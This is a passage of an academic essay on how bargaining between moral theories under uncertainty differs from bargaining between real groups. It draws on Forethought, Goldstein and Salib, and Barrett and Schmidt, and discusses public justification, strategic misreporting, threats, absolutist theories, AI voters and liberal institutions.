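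A fair deal between groups can therefore be a poor guess about what is right. Forethought distinguishes procedures that give everyone what they want from procedures that pool everyone's best guesses, and the two can lead to opposite decisions even when people's beliefs are the same. Suppose a hundred people can all profit from a factory staffed by digital minds, and each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the minds would suffer terribly. If these people care mostly about money, a procedure that gives them what they want will open the factory by unanimous vote. A procedure that pools their views about whether opening it is right, and takes the stakes into account, may well keep it closed.

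Pooling guesses isn't always better, though. Suppose three groups own 70, 20 and 10 per cent of all resources, and the only thing of value is either bliss or wisdom. Each group independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right one.

| Procedure | Expected share of resources used well | Chance that none are used well |
|---|---|---|
| Each group uses its own share | 60% | 6% |
| Everyone follows the most powerful group | 60% | 40% |
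| Everyone follows the majority of groups | 65% | 35% |

If the right value is linear in resources, following the majority is slightly better than dividing them. If it is satiable and needs less than a tenth of the resources, division is much better, because it succeeds 94 per cent of the time. This advantage comes from hedging against error, and it would remain even if the groups had got their shares by luck.

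Pooling also requires people who, like Kira, want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought suspects that many people would dismiss open-ended moral reflection as senseless, or see the person they might become after it as alien and undesirable.

An agent's moral theories can also take account of powerless beings. Forethought notes that much past moral progress came from groups that protested, went on strike and argued on their own behalf. The roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day cannot do this. In a moral parliament, someone with 30 per cent credence in a theory that gives chickens moral weight gives that theory 30 per cent of the seats, whereas in a bargain between groups, chickens get only what people with power will give up for them.

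Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), are more hopeful that moral truth will win out in a free society. They argue that someone who retreats to the desert to avoid being convinced of an unwelcome moral truth may die there without passing on his views. To spread them, he has to talk to other people, who may change his mind. They acknowledge that this favours the truth only if open discussion favours true views over views that are merely good at spreading. A person who expects the catchiest ideology to win has no reason to treat its success as evidence that it is true.

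### Objections as evidence and as claims

A moral parliament wrongs nobody when it outvotes a theory such as virtue ethics, whereas a government that forces a deal on a citizen may wrong her even if the deal is good.

Public reason liberals hold that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) ask whether someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should want governments to follow this rule. They use MEC to answer the question and leave bargaining approaches for later work.

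A government can enforce a law that is wrong or fail to enforce one that is needed. Giving every reasonable person a veto makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so defending this rule requires some reason to worry more about the first.

Barrett and Schmidt find several reasons against imposing laws on people who reject them. If a reasonable person rejects a law, there is a significant chance that she is right. Some moral theories hold that imposing laws on people who reject them is disrespectful, and no plausible theory holds that doing so is good in itself. Many theories also hold that coercion needs a special justification, while none holds that failing to coerce is wrong in itself.

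These reasons are strongest if the veto is hard to use, for example if a person can block a law only when she finds it worse than having no law. Suppose two people both think that having no law on some subject would be disastrous. Each has a favourite law that the other considers disastrous, and both find a third law acceptable. The government could pass nothing if a law had to be everyone's first choice, but under this veto rule it can pass the third law. MEC would probably recommend that law too if the two people's views were about equally credible.

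The rule still fails when people disagree about who has moral status. Some reasonable people think that animals have none, and would reject severe restrictions on meat as worse than no restrictions. But farms kill more than 100 billion animals a year, and Barrett and Schmidt argue that even someone with 5 per cent credence that factory farming is wrong should consider it disastrous in expectation. The same problem arises when people disagree about the moral status of people in other countries and in the far future. Calling the objectors unreasonable would not help much. Philosophers seriously defend some of their views, so an account of reasonableness that excluded them would exclude people who might well be right.

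Barrett and Schmidt conclude that governments should give a lot of weight to justifying laws to everyone, but should sometimes override objections when the moral stakes are high. Objections should count for more when they are more serious or more people share them.

A citizen's objection to a law is evidence that the law is wrong, and it may also give her a claim against being coerced. Barrett and Schmidt think objections from foreigners are evidence too, but they give more weight to objections from people who live under the law, partly because it coerces them. A moral theory's verdict matters only as evidence, and the agent has already accounted for that evidence when setting her credence.

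Citizens can complain about a tyranny of the majority, but if an agent ignores a theory in which she has 1 per cent credence, the only possible objection is that the theory might be true. An agent's freedom to ignore such a theory doesn't show that a government may ignore 1 per cent of its citizens. An agent does consider fairness to people, but as part of some of her moral theories.

The two cases come closest when a government itself has to act under moral uncertainty. Barrett and Schmidt consider whose credences it should use. It could use those of a particular citizen, or any that a rational person might have. It could also treat the share of the population that holds each view as its own credence in that view, which would make society a moral parliament. Barrett and Schmidt leave open how to combine people's beliefs in this way and whose beliefs to include. This method would also give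 a very high credence to a state religion that everyone learns at school, even though the number of people who hold a view is good evidence for it only if they reached it fairly independently.

### Honest delegates and strategic people

A theorist can stipulate that imaginary delegates are honest, keep their promises and do not know the real voting rule. Newberry and Ord suggest using such stipulations to prevent strategic voting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that most voting systems sometimes reward people for misrepresenting their preferences, but delegates who do not know this have no reason to misrepresent theirs.

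Unlike moral theories, real groups have a reason to misrepresent their values, and they can gain by doing so under the Nash rule. Suppose two groups with equal power bargain over a stock of resources, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The first group's score equals its share of the resources. The second group's score is the fourth root of its share, so its first few resources matter most. The Nash rule gives the second group 20 per cent. If it can persuade the first group that its score also equals its share, it gets 50 per cent. Its true score then rises from 0.67 to 0.84, while the first group's falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

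Delegates in a moral parliament can't misreport their scores, because the agent assigns them. But the agent can cheat for her own benefit. For example, Kira likes pork pie, so she could easily talk herself into a lower credence in No Pork, the theory that eating pork is wrong.

A deal between moral theories is also easier to keep, because one person needs only enough resolve to act on it. Two groups need some way to monitor and punish each other, or the ironclad contracts that Forethought hopes superintelligent AI will provide. A model in which theories always reach an efficient deal is therefore little evidence about whether groups would reach one. The difficulty of enforcing deals between groups is also not an objection to a moral parliament.

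In Forethought's example of a threat, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If Alice and Bob were moral theories, a theorist could rule out the threat by choosing as the disagreement point the outcome in which each theory spends its own share on what it values. Mistreating animals has no value on Alice's theory, so the threat would not affect the bargain. In a society, the disagreement point is whatever Alice will do if Bob refuses, and she may be able to commit to carrying out the threat. A law against threats might help, but the groups would have to agree to it, and Forethought is not confident that a reliable system would be stable and acceptable to all of them. It adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion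 even if nobody carries out a threat.

### Theories that fit the model badly

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call talk of theories bargaining "only metaphorical", and the metaphor suits some theories better than others. Kaczmarek and colleagues limit their marketplace to theories that score options on an interval scale, where a unit is the same size everywhere, like a degree Celsius. Scalar utilitarianism has such a scale because it ranks outcomes by total welfare without forbidding any act, but absolutist deontology, which only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, does not obviously have one.

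The Nash rule needs these numbers. Suppose a theory ranks A above B and B above C without specifying by how much. The agent has equal credence in a second theory, which scores A, B and C at 0, 6 and 10, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst score. She could represent the first theory's ranking equally well by the scores 10, 9 and 0 or by 10, 1 and 0, but the rule selects B with the first set and a fair coin toss between A and C with the second.

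She could switch to a rule that uses only rankings, such as Lloyd's or the Borda count, but she would throw away the second theory's scores.

Theories that reject expected value cause problems when the bargain involves lotteries. Under a theory that ranks gambles by their worst possible result, a 1 per cent chance of a terrible act is as bad as a 99 per cent chance. The theory's delegate would give up nothing to reduce the chance from 99 per cent to 1 per cent, but might then give up almost everything to remove the last 1 per cent.

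Under other theories, the bargain itself is wrong. Suppose a theory forbids all lying. Its delegate could accept one lie today if the other delegates agreed to rule out ten later ones. The agent would then tell fewer lies, but the theory forbids lying even to prevent more lies, so a delegate who took the deal would no longer be representing it.

The agent could instead imagine a delegate who refuses every deal, in which case the theory gets only its default share of her money or its chance in a lottery. Or she could treat the ban as a limit on what the other delegates may propose. That meets the theory's requirement, but it also gives a veto to every absolutist theory in which she has any credence, which is a form of fanaticism.

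Groups that refuse to trade sacred values for ordinary goods pose some of the same difficulties. A group that would not sell a holy site for any amount of money cannot give its negotiators a price for it. If every such group has a veto, a small one can block a settlement that everyone else wants.

But a group can compromise in ways that a theory cannot, because its members usually want other things as well, may accept an apology or a guarantee where a payment would offend them, and can reinterpret what their values require. Forethought notes that polygamy was a defining feature of the Mormon Church until the US federal government put intense pressure on the church. In 1890 its president reported a revelation that plural marriage should end, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The church survived this change, but an absolute ban on lying that came to allow some lies would be a different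 theory, and the agent would have to ask how likely that theory was to be true. So even though religious groups often find a way to compromise, that is no reason to expect a delegate for an absolutist theory to do the same.

### Copies

Dividing a theory into identical copies doesn't increase its weight, as long as the bargaining rule uses the agent's credences as exponents, but copying a voter gives that voter's preferences more weight. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI systems are much cheaper to produce than people, and that their makers can shape their preferences more precisely than parents can shape a child's. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could in effect buy elections.

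Suppose 900 people support one linear value and 100 support an incompatible one, and they bargain under the Nash rule with head counts as weights. If neither side gets anything without a deal, the smaller group gets 10 per cent of the resources. If it creates 1,700 digital minds that share its values, it gets two thirds. If the weights depend on how much each group originally owned, the smaller group still gets 10 per cent, and its 1,800 members each get less.

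Ownership therefore looks like a safer basis for a bargain, but it treats the new minds as if they were copies of a theory. If they can be happy or suffer, they may have claims of their own, and it isn't their fault that their makers gave them few resources. But their beliefs provide almost no evidence about which values are correct. If someone builds a thousand minds to believe that wisdom is valuable, their agreement is no reason to believe it. The number of minds could therefore matter a great deal in dividing resources fairly, but hardly at all in deciding which values to accept.

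Goldstein and Salib suggest several constitutional remedies. A state could deny the vote to AI systems that merely carry out one person's wishes, limit the total share of AI votes, or restrict how fast AI systems reproduce. It could also require new systems to vary randomly in ideology, so that nobody could mass-produce supporters. They think the right choice depends partly on whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally, and on how that wellbeing relates to human wellbeing.

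### The case for existing institutions

Goldstein and Salib argue more broadly that markets and democracy, with some adaptation, can manage the far future without radically new institutions. They compare those who disagree to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism, such as downward pressure on wages, but did not foresee how liberal societies would respond to them.

Much of their case depends on differences between people and moral theories. People often cannot say exactly what they want, but they reveal it when they choose between goods at different prices. Voters who do not know which policy would be best can still tell when things are going badly and vote the government out. The losing side accepts an election result because it may win the next one, and individual rights protect minorities in the meantime. A person who already knows how her moral theories score every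 option does not need prices to learn what they favor, and she does not need future elections to stop them from revolting.

Goldstein and Salib are also sceptical of proposals for groups with different values to negotiate a lasting settlement and build AI systems to enforce it. Contracts, laws and elections already let people make commitments of different strengths and lengths. They find it unclear why anyone would prefer the strongest and longest commitment AI could make possible.

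They also think Forethought is too pessimistic about trade between groups with linear values. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in converting matter into computers. Both would gain from the time saved, because more of the cosmos passes out of reach with every year of delay. Calculations that divide a fixed stock of resources leave out this gain.

Better technology may not help a small group much, however. Suppose it doubles the value that every group can get from its resources. A linear group with a tenth of the resources then achieves twice as much, but the best feasible future is also twice as good, so the group still achieves only about a tenth of what is possible.

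A supporter of a designed settlement can reply that markets and elections need a starting point. According to economic theory, when bargaining is easy enough, people will trade their way to an efficient use of resources whoever owns them at first. But the first owners still get most of the benefit, and nobody yet owns the distant galaxies. Goldstein and Salib favour dividing such resources into clear, medium-sized, individual property rights, and would accept giving them to whoever arrives first. Choosing the first owners affects the outcome in much the same way as choosing a disagreement point. If rights went to the first arrivals, a group that was slow to build spacecraft would enter the market with very little to sell. Democracies can tax the early arrivals and break up monopolies, as Goldstein and Salib stress, but how far they do so depends on who can vote.

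Goldstein and Salib concede that market efficiency measures how well people satisfy their preferences, and that satisfying them could fail to achieve what is good if, for example, only pleasure matters. They also expect democracy's advantage in pooling information to shrink as new technology makes individual predictions more accurate. Elections would still help to correct mistakes, but only those that a later government can undo, and taking back a galaxy from settlers who left a million years earlier would be much harder than repealing a tax.

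A settlement does not have to replace liberal institutions either. Goldstein and Salib want to prevent ordinary majorities from changing many of the rules about AI voters. Legislatures could give the same protection to an agreement that reserves a small share of cosmic resources for values that need very little.

Goldstein and Salib's best response is to ask what the alternative would achieve in practice. They imagine a small group with good morals that plans to seize power and steer society indefinitely. The plan has a 20 per cent chance of producing a future worth half of the maximum, so its expected value is 10 per cent of the maximum, while liberal institutions would be certain to produce 45 per cent. Even if liberalism could achieve only 10 per cent, they argue, it would still be the best choice unless an alternative could do better.

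These figures are only illustrative, and a voluntary agreement is very different from a coup. If MacAskill is right that we can expect the future to achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value, even a mediocre agreement might be an improvement. But its supporters would have to show that real groups would accept it and keep to it. Models of bargaining between moral theories can't help with that, because the theorist assumes that the delegates will do both.
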